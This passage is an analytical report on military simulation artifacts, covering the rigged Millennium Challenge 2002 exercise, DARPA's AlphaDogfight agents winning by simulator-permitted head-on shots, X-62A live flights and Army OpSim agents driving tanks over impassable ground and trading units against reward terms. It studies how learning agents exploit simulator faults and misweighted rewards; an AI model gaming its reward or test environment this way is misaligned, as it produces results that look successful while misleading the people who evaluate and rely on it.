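Most of these reasons concern staff, computers and secrecy, and would not apply in a war. For example, a shortage of memory on a computer in Virginia would not have stopped a real enemy from shooting down an airliner.

The control group changed the night rules twice in two days. In the last version, Red could not start a fight on land at night but Blue could. Jones presents this as a general limit on Red after the restart, but in the messages Van Riper copied into his memo, it applies only to the night shift. In its final report, which Zenko quotes, Joint Forces Command agreed that the changes had caused confusion and "potentially provided the blue team operational advantages".

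A different kind of omission involved terrorist attacks. Red used terrorist groups to threaten governments that gave Blue bases and to disrupt Blue's supplies. Van Riper counts 13 successful attacks elsewhere in the region and nine in Blue's area of operations. The simulator registered the attacks, but the control group did not work out what most of them would have done to Blue, so those attacks did Blue no harm.

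From 29 July the control group also took over Red's decisions, bypassing Van Riper and sending orders to his chief of staff. One set of orders told Red to switch on its air-defence radars so that Blue could find and bomb them. In a second phase, the control group would turn off any that survived. According to Zenko, the group also forbade Red to fire on the transport aircraft bringing in Blue's troops. Later, when Blue could not find the Red general in the simulation, the control group scripted his location each day until a raid killed him on 9 August. Van Riper had stepped down as commander six days into the exercise and stayed on as an adviser.

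Van Riper was not a neutral witness. Zenko describes him as a prominent sceptic of the concepts who had set out to expose their weaknesses by winning. But he considered several of the restrictions minor, and his opponents eventually agreed with his most serious charge. According to the final report, as quoted by Zenko, Joint Forces Command constrained Red until "the end state was scripted", which ensured a Blue victory.

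### What may have favoured Red

Kernan made the main case for the other side at the September briefing. The amphibious ships in the live exercise had to keep to narrow training lanes near the coast, away from commercial traffic. The simulation copied the live ships' positions, which put the simulated ships close to the enemy shore. Kernan said the Navy would normally have stayed over the horizon, at a range where its defences could work. He said nobody had thought about this until the ships appeared off the beach, and "that's about the time he attacked".

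Distance gives a crew time to react. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second covers 10 kilometres in about half a minute and 100 kilometres in five and a half minutes. If Kernan was right, much of Red's success could have come from a training regulation.

His second point was that the staff had switched off the ships' simulated self-defence systems. The naval model had been designed for the open sea, and once the simulation included civilian traffic, the ships began firing at airliners and merchant vessels. Van Riper's memo describes a different fault, which nobody had noticed and which affected only air-launched missiles, though the two may overlap. If the ships also lacked some of their defences against missiles from shore, the expert's correction left the more important error in place. Zenko's account, in which the attack overwhelmed working defences, is hard to reconcile with Kernan's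 unless only some of the systems were off.

Both claims are much better than rumour, because they come from Kernan, the officer responsible for the exercise, about a month after it ended, and Cash also referred to "modeling anomalies". But Kernan had an interest in explaining the defeat away, and he was less sure how the defences had affected the result. Asked whether cruise missiles had caused most of the losses, he called it "a possibility" and said he had not yet been able to assess what happened. He also did not say whether the carrier and cruisers had moved inshore with the amphibious ships.

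Naval Gazing's *Millennium Challenge 2002* (2018), a blog post highly critical of Van Riper, accepts Kernan's account as plausible but notes that U.S. Joint Forces Command's 752-page *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* does not give these faults as the cause of the loss. According to Zenko, the report says that Red caught Blue off guard largely because Blue kept to familiar tactics. Kernan could still be right, since predictable tactics can explain the surprise and a faulty model can explain the damage, but his two most important claims rest on one briefing.

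There is much less evidence for two other claims. One is that Red's motorcycle couriers, who carried messages the Americans could not intercept, delivered them as fast as radio. This claim appears in a comment beneath a Naval Gazing post, where the blogger attributes it to unnamed sources and says he does not know whether it is true. In his memo, Van Riper confirms that he used couriers for his most sensitive messages and kept radio for urgent tactical ones, but he does not say what delay the control group imposed. Real couriers would have been slow, as the Naval Institute's columnist pointed out at the time. But a strike planned in advance needs few messages, so instant couriers would have helped Red more in the fighting that followed.

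The other claim is that Red's boats carried missiles so heavy that they would have sunk real boats. Naval Gazing attributes it to the naval analyst Stuart Slade, who also alleged that Van Riper made up the forces for his attack. The post cites no document for either allegation and considers this version somewhat less likely than the others. Van Riper's account of how Red had to justify its equipment is evidence against it, although the account is his own. If the small boats had little effect, their missiles also cannot explain the loss of the fleet.

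Some also suspect that Van Riper exploited the timetable. Kernan told reporters that Van Riper "knew exactly when we were going to have to do certain things", but a few minutes earlier he had told them that Van Riper did not know about some of the scheduling limits. Van Riper writes that the control group had cut his computer off from Blue's data. Under the definition used here, if the ships were within easy range only because of a training lane, the attack was an exploit even if Van Riper thought he was seeing an ordinary naval blunder.

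Fighting the battle again with the fleet over the horizon and its defences working would have settled the dispute. Kernan told reporters that this was the advantage of simulation, because without live troops "you go back and you redo it". None of these accounts mentions such a rerun. The expert subtracted the air-launched hits from the damage, and that is still the only correction for which anyone has given a result.

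### Refloating the fleet and using the results

Refloating the fleet was a reasonable decision. The services had pulled troops from their normal schedules, and the C-17 transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours. Ending the exercise after a ten-minute battle would have wasted most of the training. Zenko and Naval Gazing both defend the restart, and the reporter who pressed Kernan on it said he understood that restarts happen in wargames.

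By ruling that only four ships had sunk, the control group recorded a scheduling decision as a combat result. It could instead have recorded the expert's estimate, noted the doubts about the models, and returned the ships to play by decree. Van Riper warned that similar gaps between the models' results and the official ones continued for air and land forces, so an analyst could reach different conclusions depending on which set he used. The Naval Institute's columnist was already comparing the reversal with the cancelled carrier losses in Japan's games before Midway. Joint Forces Command did not hide the defeat completely. Kernan confirmed it in September, and according to Jones, the final report called the loss of the carrier group "moderately unsuccessful".

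Kernan argued that Van Riper had mistaken an experiment for an exercise. An exercise trains forces in existing doctrine, he said, whereas an experiment tests a hypothesis, so the people running it have to set conditions that let the test take place. This defence is fair for some of the tests. At one point the control group forced Blue into a risky raid on short notice, and Kernan said the aim was to see whether the commander could gather intelligence and plan in a hurry, not to win. Scripting the enemy does little harm to that test, but it ruins a test of whether the new way of fighting defeats an enemy who adapts, because that test depended most on the opponent being free to win.

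Some people used the results for that kind of claim. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expeditionary Test* quotes Lieutenant General William Hobbins, who commanded the air and space forces in the experiment, as saying that stealth aircraft had managed to "kick down the door" of the enemy's air defences. Hobbins does not say which attacks he meant, so some may have come before the scripting began. But success against radars that Red had been ordered to switch on would not be evidence that stealth works. Even with this help, Van Riper did not think Blue had shown that its operations were rapid or decisive. By his count, Blue took 23 days to get enough forces in place to go on the offensive, and Red still held the southern mainland at the end.

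Zenko writes that officials afterwards insisted every major concept had been validated. But Kernan said at the September briefing that only two of the four main concepts were going forward for approval. Effects-based operations needed more work, he said, and operational net assessment lacked supporting tools. That left a standing headquarters staff and a group for coordinating with civilian agencies.

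The sea battle had given him good reason to hold back the last of these, whatever was wrong with the damage models. Cash, who could follow both sides, saw the attack coming and wondered why Blue's staff did not. Bell had sensed it from talking with his commanders, but his staff got no warning from the analysis meant to predict Red's moves. Van Riper quotes an American intelligence summary from 15 July, which noted that Red seemed to be training to hit a valuable US ship with surface-launched and air-launched weapons at nearly the same moment. The staff had failed to foresee the attack before any missile was launched, so the switched-off defences and the missiles that could not hit their targets do not explain that failure. Cash told the reporters that operational net assessment had "obviously" failed.

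## The AlphaDogfight Trials and the head-on gun attack

AI fighter pilots can be tested in a real aircraft, though this is expensive. No such test was possible for the missile attack simulated in 2002, since nobody could send a real fleet into the Gulf to see whether the missiles would sink it. In 2020, the American military pitted AI pilots against each other and against a human in simulated F-16s. From December 2022, it let their successors fly a real F-16.

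The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's high-risk research agency, ran the AlphaDogfight Trials as the first step in a programme called Air Combat Evolution. DARPA wanted pilots to trust AI to fly in close combat so that they could concentrate on the wider battle. Eight teams entered agents for one-against-one dogfights. The finals took place online from 18 to 20 August 2020, and the winner was Falco, an agent from Heron Systems, a company of about 30 people. Falco then fought an Air Force pilot known only by his call sign, Banger, who had graduated from the service's elite instructor course. Falco won all five fights, most of them by flying straight at him and shooting as the two aircraft closed.

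### A gun without bullets

The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator for the contest, and its staff describe it in *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022). The simulator's core was JSBSim, open-source software that calculates how an aircraft responds to its controls. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021), by the runners-up at Lockheed Martin, gives the fullest account of the combat rules. An agent could adjust its controls 50 times per simulated second, and it received the exact position, speed and orientation of both aircraft.

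An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a narrow cone ahead of its nose. The simulated gun fired no bullets. Most accounts give the cone's angle as 1 degree, but Pope and colleagues give 2 degrees, apparently because they measure the full width instead of the angle from the centre line. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was (3,000 − d)/2,500, so an aircraft did damage twice as fast from 1,000 feet as from 2,000. A fight ended when either aircraft ran out of health, or in a draw after 300 seconds.

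### How the agents learned to attack head-on

Heron trained Falco in a league, a population of agents that learn by fighting one another. According to Aviation Week's *DARPA*, an article on the final, the league had 102 agents with different rewards, neural networks and ways of controlling the aircraft. Falco's reward was simple and depended mainly on how directly its nose pointed at the opponent and on its distance from the opponent. In Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020), Heron's vice president, Brett Darcey, said that nobody had told the agents to shoot head-on.

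He thinks the tactic came out of the competition. The standard manoeuvres aim to get behind the opponent, and as the agents mastered them, they became so hard to catch that many fights ended in draws. Some agents then found they could win by shooting at the merge, the moment when two aircraft fly towards and past each other. Heron kept the agents with the highest win rates, which were the ones that attacked head-on.

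Win rate gives no credit for a draw, but a real pilot survives one. Few air forces would prefer an agent that wins six fights and dies in four to one that draws all ten, even though the first has the higher win rate.

Lockheed's agent had three separately trained policies and a fourth program that switched between them. One policy earned reward for sitting behind the opponent's tail. The rewards for the other two did not depend on the direction of attack, and Pope and colleagues report that both learned to attack from every direction, including head-on. Since two teams with different training methods arrived at the same tactic, the simulator's rules are a more likely cause than a quirk of Heron's software.

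Reports of the training often exaggerate how many dogfights Falco fought. Heron trained Falco for about five weeks on at least 4 billion examples, which Aviation Week also describes as billions of dogfights. Darcey explained that the examples were time steps, which he thought lasted a tenth of a second each, and that Falco had 31 years of flying time. (Four billion such steps come to about 13 years, so the steps must have been longer or more numerous.) Thirty-one years is just under a billion seconds, so billions of dogfights would have lasted less than a second each. Falco must have fought far fewer, though still more than any human pilot could in a career.

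### The results

Falco beat Lockheed's agent 16 fights to 4 in the final, partly because its aim was steadier. Heron had trained it to make smooth corrections about ten times a second, while many rivals made 50. Lockheed's agent landed 7% more shots, but they came from further away and did less damage. It also seemed to break off its attack inside 800 feet to get into a better position for the next pass, while Falco kept attacking.

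The damage formula penalized this caution. If two aircraft close at a constant speed and one keeps its cone on the other from 3,000 feet down to 500, the last 300 feet make up 12% of the distance but provide 23% of the damage. Pope and colleagues write that their agent usually died in the first head-on exchange, leaving Falco with little health. When it survived, it could generally gain the advantage. In training, they had given both aircraft ten times the normal health so that fights would last longer, and they suspect this taught the agent to value its future position over immediate damage.

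In The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander's Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*, a Navy squadron commander counted 15 valid gun attacks by Falco and none by Banger. In the fifth fight, Banger avoided the early head-on shots and drew Falco down towards the minimum altitude of 1,000 feet, below which an aircraft lost automatically. Heron's agents had once gone below that limit in almost half of their defensive fights, but the team had trained them not to. Falco got behind Banger and won, so the head-on attack was not its only way to win. Lockheed's agent also beat a graduate of the instructor course 5–0, again with many shots from the front and side.

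If Falco and Banger had been equally good, Falco would have had a 1 in 32 chance of winning all five decided fights, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The doubts are about the simulator, and Colonel Dan Javorsek, who ran the programme for DARPA, raised them. He said in The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020) that "modeling and simulation is doomed to succeed" and that the agents might have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact".

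### What the simulator left out

In training, American pilots may not pass within 500 feet of each other. They also may not fire at an angle of more than 135 degrees from the opponent's tail, where 180 degrees is head-on. The simulator enforced neither limit. Javorsek told Aviation Week that both aircraft "were violating routinely". The Center for Public Integrity reports that Falco veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision.

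Those close passes resulted from firing for as long as possible. They earned no extra damage, because the gun stopped working at 500 feet. Two aircraft flying toward each other at 400 miles an hour each close that distance in less than half a second, which leaves little time to turn away.

What happened when two aircraft collided is less clear. Pope and colleagues describe only two ways to lose health: being hit by the opponent's gun and dropping below the minimum altitude. If that list is complete, the aircraft could have flown through each other unharmed. But they do not say so, and DeMay and colleagues, whose laboratory built the simulator, do not mention a collision rule either. Lockheed penalised its agent for getting too close, but only when it was behind the opponent and risked overshooting. Falco's last-second turns do not settle the question, since it had to turn for its next attack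 whether or not a collision would have harmed it.

According to the Center for Public Integrity, one combat reason for the 500-foot rule is that a pilot who destroys an aircraft at very short range may fly into the wreckage and suck metal into the engine. In the simulator, each fight ended with the kill, before the winner reached the debris, so even a perfect model of the wreckage could not have changed the score. As in the earlier calculation with invented figures, the head-on attack would be a mistake only if debris and collisions brought down enough attackers, and none of the participants estimates how many that would be.

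Falco also never had to decide when to shoot. Ben Bell, Heron's lead developer, told Aviation Week that the cone made it unnecessary to teach this decision, for which there is little data. A real pilot must aim ahead of a moving target because bullets take time to arrive, whereas the cone did damage when the nose pointed directly at the target. That simplification probably helped ordinary turning attacks more than head-on ones, since an aircraft flying straight at the attacker hardly moves across the line of fire. A real head-on shot is hard because there is so little time. The Navy commander estimates that a pilot has about three seconds to track, judge and fire while avoiding the other aircraft, and he considers it a low-probability shot even without the ban.

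The attack depended on aim, so perfect information mattered a great deal. At 1,000 feet, an aiming error of one degree moves a shot about 17 feet. An error of 20 feet in the opponent's sideways position would have made a perfectly aimed shot miss, but the simulator gave the agents the exact position. DeMay and colleagues call this aspect of the agents' success "unrealistic". Darcey readily agreed that Falco had a great advantage, but said the point had been to show that people should take the technology seriously.

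The simulator probably made Banger look better than he would have in the air in one respect, because he felt none of the strain of hard turns. He sat in a chair with a virtual-reality headset, while the turns in the last fight reached nine times the force of gravity. The Navy commander once endured that force in a centrifuge for about 30 seconds, then went home and took a nap. In a real aircraft, Banger might have tired or blacked out.

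### Whether the head-on attack would work in a war

The training rules do not apply in war, where an enemy is free to fire head-on, so a simulator that allows the shot is more realistic in this respect than the exercises in which pilots practise. Banger thought that those exercises had shaped his habits. He told Aviation Week that he might not be comfortable flying so close or taking such a shot, and that "the AI would exploit that". He said of an autonomous aircraft in a real fight, "I would love to have it take that high-aspect gunshot on the enemy".

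His argument is good as far as it concerns the rules. The missing 500-foot limit is an artifact if the claim is that Falco could train safely alongside people, but not if the claim is about combat. But collisions and debris would still be dangers in a war, and the training rule exists partly to avoid them. His point about habits also weakens the result as a comparison between AI and human pilots. Falco had practised the head-on attack for years of simulated time, while Banger's training had forbidden it. A fairer match would have given Banger months to practise it too.

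In Sandboxx News' *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight*, Bell said that Falco gave equal weight to damaging its opponent and protecting itself, and would take a head-on pass if it estimated a 51% chance of a kill. That is reasonable if one of the two aircraft is sure to go down and losing the agent's own aircraft is as bad as a kill is good. If losing the aircraft and its pilot is ten times as bad, the pass is worth taking only when the chance of a kill is above about 91%. For a cheap uncrewed drone, 51% might be the right threshold. Bell said that Heron could make the agent more careful.

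According to the Center for Public Integrity, Falco killed other agents 213 times and died 16 times, or in 7% of the fights that had a loser. Falco started each fight in a new aircraft, but a human pilot with the same record would probably be dead within ten such fights.

In March 2021 Javorsek drew a much broader conclusion from the contest than he had on the day. In his slides for a defence-industry conference, *Air Combat Simulation and Training* (Javorsek, 2021), he called it "not debatable" that pilots without AI assistance will lose to an opponent who has it. The five fights show that reinforcement learning can produce very precise flying and aiming in a detailed flight model, but they cannot support his broader claim because they were fought with perfect information and no missiles. In the same slides, however, he listed validation among the challenges and set out a plan to move from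 simulation to drones and then to combat aircraft.

### From the simulator to a real F-16

According to Johns Hopkins APL, it began in 2021 by adding missiles, a gun for precise short-range shots, fights with up to two aircraft on each side and "safety considerations" to the simulator. *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who had taken over the programme, as saying that the earlier simulations had no rules on how "not to break the airplane" by overloading its structure. The team added such rules to the agents' training before the live flights. A Defense Department statement quoted by DefenseScoop (2024) mentions new methods for training agents to follow the safety rules and testing whether they did. These covered collisions with aircraft and the ground, the combat training rules, and where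 an agent could fire.

DARPA had planned to fly small drones next but went straight to the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. Agents from four organisations flew it over several days in December 2022, with a safety pilot on board and only simulated opponents and weapons. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which it does not describe.

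Pope and colleagues found that the same agent's outputs differed by around a millionth on a different type of graphics processor. These differences accumulated over thousands of control steps and sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team responded by rounding the agent's inputs and outputs. Rounding can't remove the difference between a real aircraft and its flight model, which is far larger than a millionth.

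Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the X-62A team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights in less than a year. The team could evidently correct and retest its software quickly, but the number of changed lines is a poor measure of how wrong the simulator had been, because many of the changes may have had nothing to do with its errors. Johns Hopkins APL lists new agents, test points and control laws among the components that changed between flights.

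The X-62A first fought a human-piloted F-16 in September 2023. The flights began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks and finished with nose-to-nose engagements. The safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights, and the head of the Test Pilot School told The Debrief that there were "no violations of the training rules". This is good evidence that the new training worked, because the agents now had to obey rules that both sides had routinely broken in 2020, and they obeyed them in a real aircraft.

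The flights are much weaker evidence about the tactic that won the trials. Kohler reports that the aircraft came as close as 2,000 feet. Under the 2020 damage formula, an attacker who closes at constant speed and turns away at 2,000 feet can do only 16% of the damage possible by continuing to 500 feet. The live fights therefore stopped well short of the distances at which Falco had done most of its damage, since testing the danger of debris would have put two crews at risk. Hefron would not say who won the dogfights because the results were classified.

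Other artifacts remained after the dogfights. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), written by an Air Force test pilot, notes that the X-62A still lacked real sensors and had not faced uncooperative opponents. The War Zone's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI 'Brain'* reports that an agent on the X-62A has since used an infrared sensor under the aircraft to find, track and intercept a training jet. This begins to address the perfect information that agents had in 2020, although an interception requires less precise aim than a gun attack.

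Software outside the agent can also enforce a safety rule, whether or not the agent has learned it. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes software that keeps an aircraft within set limits whatever its pilot commands. In September 2024 it passed all 14 test points on the X-62A, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. A human was flying, so the tests do not show how well the software would work with an agent that had learned to fly at the edge of those limits.

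### Training in randomised simulators

In 2025, the Test Pilot School and Lockheed Martin tried a different remedy in a project called Have Remy. They trained agents to dodge missiles using domain randomisation, which gives uncertain quantities in the simulator new values from one training run to the next. In a flight simulator, these might include the aircraft's weight, its drag or the delay before it responds. A policy that works only at one exact value of the drag will fail in most runs, so training favours policies that work across a range of values. If the real aircraft falls within that range, the policy should work on it too.

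Lockheed trained dozens of agents this way in simplified simulators, and the best moved on to more detailed ones. Aerospace America reports that at least five then flew the X-62A on about six flights in the autumn. They mostly behaved as expected, though some of their manoeuvres were unfamiliar to fighter pilots. To turn left, one agent banked right and pushed the nose down, which left the crew floating out of their seats. Such a manoeuvre might have been an exploit in a simulator that left out the crew, but the real aircraft could at least fly it.

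Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) says that more than 100 test points demonstrated "robust sim-to-real transfer". Lockheed developed the agents and gives no figures for how closely the flights matched the simulations. However, the Air Force participants who spoke to Aerospace America agreed that the method had worked. The engineers also recreated the agents' in-flight behaviour in the simulator, found faults there and sent corrected software back to the aircraft within hours. The students gave feedback on software that monitored how well each agent reproduced its simulated performance in the air.

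Have Remy used simulated missiles even when the aircraft was real, so it tested whether the agents could carry out their manoeuvres in a real F-16 but not whether those manoeuvres would defeat a real missile. If the simulated missile turned more slowly than a real one, for example, an agent could have learned to exploit that and would have kept succeeding in live flights.

Randomisation has a similar limit, because it protects only against errors in the quantities that the designers choose to vary. Varying the drag and weight of Falco's aircraft would not have taught it to avoid debris, because none of the runs would have contained any. The designers would first have had to add debris to the simulator, and could then have varied how dangerous it was if they were unsure.

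Too much variation also makes an agent overly cautious. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) trained a policy for a small drone while varying the aircraft's parameters by up to 30%, and the drone then intercepted targets in real flight. But the paper calls the policy "very conservative" and says such wide variation lowers performance and may not have been necessary. It proposes reducing the safety margins and flying again until the policy fails.

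## Learning agents in the US Army's OpSim simulator

Army researchers have to train and evaluate an AI commander of ground forces almost entirely in simulation, because the Army cannot put an untested program in command of a brigade. The Air Force, by contrast, could check its agents in a real F-16. The Army Research Laboratory built its first AI commanders in the year to October 2020. The scenario, Tiger Claw, came from an officers' course at Fort Benning in Georgia. In it, a Blue task force with tanks, infantry fighting vehicles, artillery and helicopters must cross a dry river bed, destroy a weaker Red force and seize the ground beyond.

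The laboratory built this battle twice, once in a modified StarCraft II and once in OpSim, a planning tool that connects to the Army's command software. Officers draw up several plans, and OpSim simulates each one many times against possible enemy plans, then ranks the officers' plans by casualties, fuel, ammunition and other measures. *Peering Through the Fog of War* (Park, Logie and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpSim can run the five-hour battle 270 times in under three seconds. Few military simulators are fast enough for reinforcement learning, and OpSim's makers had to add an interface before an agent could use it.

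### Actions, rewards and results

Goecks and colleagues gave the OpSim agent 12 actions for its units. A unit could do nothing, move in any of four directions, speed up, slow down, turn towards its goal, halt, fire, call for artillery fire or react to contact with the enemy. The agent received 17 kinds of information, none of which described the terrain. They included each unit's position, damage, ammunition and distance from its goal, and the enemies it could detect.

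The two versions of the battle rewarded different things.

| Event | OpSim | StarCraft II version |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy unit destroyed | +1 | +10 |
| Own unit destroyed | −1 | −10 |
| Enemy unit damaged | +0.5 | none |
| Own unit damaged | −0.5 | none |
| Each kilometre from the goal, at every step | −0.01 | none |
| Crossing the river bed | none | +10 |
| Retreating across it | none | −10 |

The agent trained on 39 copies of OpSim running in parallel, which simulated 212,000 battles in 44 hours. That is about 120 years of fighting if each battle lasts the scenario's full five hours. The researchers then froze the version of the agent with the highest average reward and ran 100 more battles. Compared with OpSim's rule-based commander, which military experts had written from Army doctrine, the learning agent cut Blue's average losses from about 4 units to 0.4 and raised Red's from 5.4 to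 8.4. It used a tactic familiar to any officer, fighting only with its tank and fighting-vehicle companies and keeping its vulnerable units away from the enemy.

The result appeared in more than one training run. *First-Year Report of ARL Director's Strategic Initiative (FY20‒23)* (Narayanan, Vindiola and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier run of 175,000 battles in which Blue's losses fell from about 4 to 0.5. But the rule-based commander destroyed about 1.4 Red units for each unit it lost, while the agent destroyed 21. An improvement this large could mean that the doctrinal rules were poor, that the agent was very good, or that OpSim overstated how well this way of fighting works. Running more battles in OpSim cannot show which explanation is right. The published comparison also covers only losses, not how often either commander took the objective.

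The StarCraft II version is weaker evidence about real combat. Its designers took weapon ranges from public sources but estimated how much damage each unit could inflict and survive, choosing values that would challenge both sides. Most units had a single weapon. The agent trained there scored slightly better than a human player who fought ten battles, and lost fewer units. But when designers adjust the strength of tanks and infantry to make a fight challenging, they also unintentionally determine which of them the agent will learn to rely on.

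### Tanks on impassable ground

The agent drove armour across impassable terrain in early experiments, but Goecks and colleagues do not say which of the two simulators had this fault. They also do not connect it with the later results over 100 battles, which they explain by the agent's choice of units.

Such a fault would matter at the river bed, which the designers of the StarCraft II map made impassable except at a few crossing points. A defender can concentrate on those points. Much of the attacker's difficulty comes from having to use them, so the battle is easier for an attacker who can cross anywhere.

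If the fault was in OpSim, the agent could not have detected that it was breaking a rule, because it had no information about the ground. It would have learned only that driving on from certain coordinates brought its tanks closer to the goal. The StarCraft II agent received images of the map, but if its tanks could cross impassable ground, its reward did not distinguish that ground from any other.

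Goecks and colleagues warn that researchers often discover exploits like this only when they examine the trained agent's behaviour. During training, researchers mostly watch the reward curve, a graph of the average total reward per battle. Because that total combines all the reward terms, the curve doesn't show whether a gain came from an exploit or from good tactics.

In an example with invented distances, a tank company starts 10 kilometres from its goal and drives straight across the river bed. It takes 20 steps, at an average of 5 kilometres from the goal, so OpSim's distance penalty subtracts 1 point. A detour to a proper crossing takes 40 steps at the same average distance and loses 2 points. The illegal route therefore scores 1 point higher, which equals the reward for destroying an enemy unit. The graph doesn't show whether a company gained that point by learning to drive over impassable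 ground or by learning to shoot better.

A sudden jump in the reward curve doesn't show that an agent has found an exploit either, because legitimate discoveries also cause jumps. In the later OpSim experiments, average reward rose sharply for a second time before the agent had fought 420,000 battles. Park and colleagues watched a video of the agent at that stage and saw that it had learned to call for artillery fire.

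Test battles in the same simulator don't catch the fault, since the tanks can cross the river bed there too. The rule-based commander would not have exposed it either if it kept to the crossings, as doctrine prescribes. The fault may have been harmless as long as officers used the simulator for its original purpose of comparing plans, because they don't plan routes through impassable ground. A learning agent's early random moves include such routes.

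Counting the vehicles on forbidden ground would have revealed the problem immediately, but someone would have had to think of doing so. A researcher who already suspected the terrain model could have checked the model directly.

### Sacrificing units

Goecks and colleagues worried that the agents were willing to sacrifice units. This is a separate problem because it comes from the reward, and it would remain even if the simulator modeled terrain and weapons perfectly.

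OpSim's reward subtracts one point for each unit lost and adds one for each enemy unit destroyed, regardless of the units' type or how many people are in them. An attack that loses three units and destroys four therefore scores one point. The distance penalty allows a stranger trade, between speed and survival. A unit 10 kilometres from its goal loses 0.1 points a step, so getting it there ten steps sooner is worth about as much as another unit's survival, or somewhat less if it spends those steps nearer the goal. A commander might accept either trade in some circumstances, but nobody consulted one when setting these values.

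The agent lost only 0.4 units on average in the 100 test battles, so it rarely made such trades. Preserving its units helped in that scenario, but it might not if Red were stronger or there were less time.

Raising the penalty for losses can create another problem, because the agent may refuse to fight. If it loses L points for each of its own units destroyed and gains 1 for each enemy unit it destroys, an attack raises its score only when it destroys more than L enemy units for each unit lost. When L is large, most attacks would lower the score. Park and colleagues note that an agent rewarded for kills and penalised for losses can learn to avoid engagements. The discount factor can also change the tactics. Goecks and colleagues cite an experiment by Boron and Darken in which adjusting it made simulated units follow different principles of war, such as massing their forces.

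In *Incorporation of Military Doctrines and Objectives into an AI Agent*, Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues (2023), a German team training agents for a similar simulator, list four reasons why the agents behave unrealistically: too little training data, too little exploration, badly defined rewards and bias in the data. Only bias in the data clearly covers a faulty simulator, since a reinforcement learning agent gets its data from the simulator. An engineer who sees tanks behaving oddly therefore has to find out which kind of fault is responsible. Correcting the terrain might stop the agent driving tanks across the river bed, but it would still lose crews needlessly if the reward gave too little weight to their survival.

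### Using the agent to test the simulator

Goecks and colleagues suggested that reinforcement learning could help find and correct faults in simulators. The Army team soon reported such a case. In the abstract of *Deep reinforcement learning to assist command and control* (2022), Park, Vindiola and colleagues write that training played an "unexpected but significant role" in strengthening OpSim, because the agent discovered and exploited weaknesses in the simulator's design. They recommend the method for testing other military systems during development.

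Park, Logie and colleagues describe a larger run from the same project, in which 100 parallel workers fought about a million battles in two weeks. They report that the agent helped to locate "unexpected behaviors in the simulator", but they don't name any of them or describe a test in which the team corrected a fault and ran the old agent again. It is reasonable to believe that the agent found real faults, since the people reporting them included OpSim's own developers, who had little reason to invent defects in their product. It remains unknown how many faults there were, how serious they were and whether the repairs worked.

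The same paper shows how hard it can be to tell a fault from a discovery. Late in training, a Blue tank company began taking a northern route that was not in the human plan. The route avoided detection and let the company attack Red's artillery. In ten test battles with this strategy, Blue destroyed every Red unit and kept most of its own. Park and colleagues present the route as an alternative for commanders to consider, and compare the potential contribution of such an agent with AlphaGo's Move 37.

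The route may be good, but Red followed a fixed plan written by people, and the terrain and equipment did not vary. The agent had about a million attempts to find a gap in that plan. A real enemy who lost his artillery that way would watch the north next time. The route also depends on OpSim correctly modeling what Red's sensors could detect there. An officer could check the lines of sight on the real ground, and the team could let Red learn as well. The team had begun training a Red agent and suggested using Blue's new strategy to improve Red's plan.

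Learning agents also miss some faults, because they exploit only errors that help them. If a simulator wrongly treated a usable bridge as blocked, the agent would learn to go somewhere else, and observers would notice nothing odd. Training an agent for each side catches errors that favour either side, but an error that makes a good option look useless to both can go undetected however long they train. Testers have to look for those faults in other ways, such as by ordering units to do things that should work.

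### Gamebreaker

In May 2020, three months before the AlphaDogfight final, DARPA started a programme that aimed to break games. Javorsek, who ran the dogfight contest, also managed this programme. According to DARPA's *Gamebreaker AI Effort Gets Under Way* (2020), nine teams, including Heron Systems and Lockheed Martin, each chose two games. They would develop a method for unbalancing the first and try it on the second to show that it was not specific to one game. Five teams chose StarCraft II. Northrop Grumman's team chose Command: Modern Operations, a detailed simulation of modern warfare whose professional edition is also a wargame.

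DARPA defined a balanced game as one in which two equally skilled players each win about half the time. The teams were to measure balance, find the rules and numbers that affected it most, and look for the tactics or rule changes that upset it most. Game companies want balance because it makes games more fun, but DARPA wanted to learn how to create imbalance and hoped to apply the methods to military wargames.

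Balance and validity are different properties, though. If both armies can drive across a river bed that real vehicles could not cross, each may still win half its battles, and the measure of balance will not detect the fault. A realistic simulation of a strong army attacking a weak one should be unbalanced. A tactic that unbalances the game is valuable in war only if it also gives an advantage outside the game, and someone has to check that separately.

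In *Game Balancing using Koopman-based Learning* (2021), Avila, Fonoberova, Javorsek and colleagues looked for numerical settings that make a game fair even when the two players have different capabilities. This is useful to a game company, but in a military simulator it could hide a fault. For example, if tanks could cross rivers when they shouldn't, a designer could weaken their guns until the win rates were equal again, without fixing the fault.

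Iain McNeil, chief executive of the publisher of Command: Modern Operations, told Defence Online that he was interested to see whether the AI would identify loopholes. DARPA's page on the completed programme does not list any loopholes that teams found or any repairs that anyone tested.

The Air Force has since considered leaving some of this work to the public. *Wargaming and AI for All* (2023), a set of slides from its innovation office, AFWERX, advises companies never to build their own games for learning agents. The slides recommend asking how many people play an existing game and what loopholes humans or agents have already found in it. A popular game has the advantage of having had thousands of unpaid testers, but Eurisko's victories show that enthusiasts can leave a winning strategy largely unexplored.

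### Testing plans in ReLeGSim

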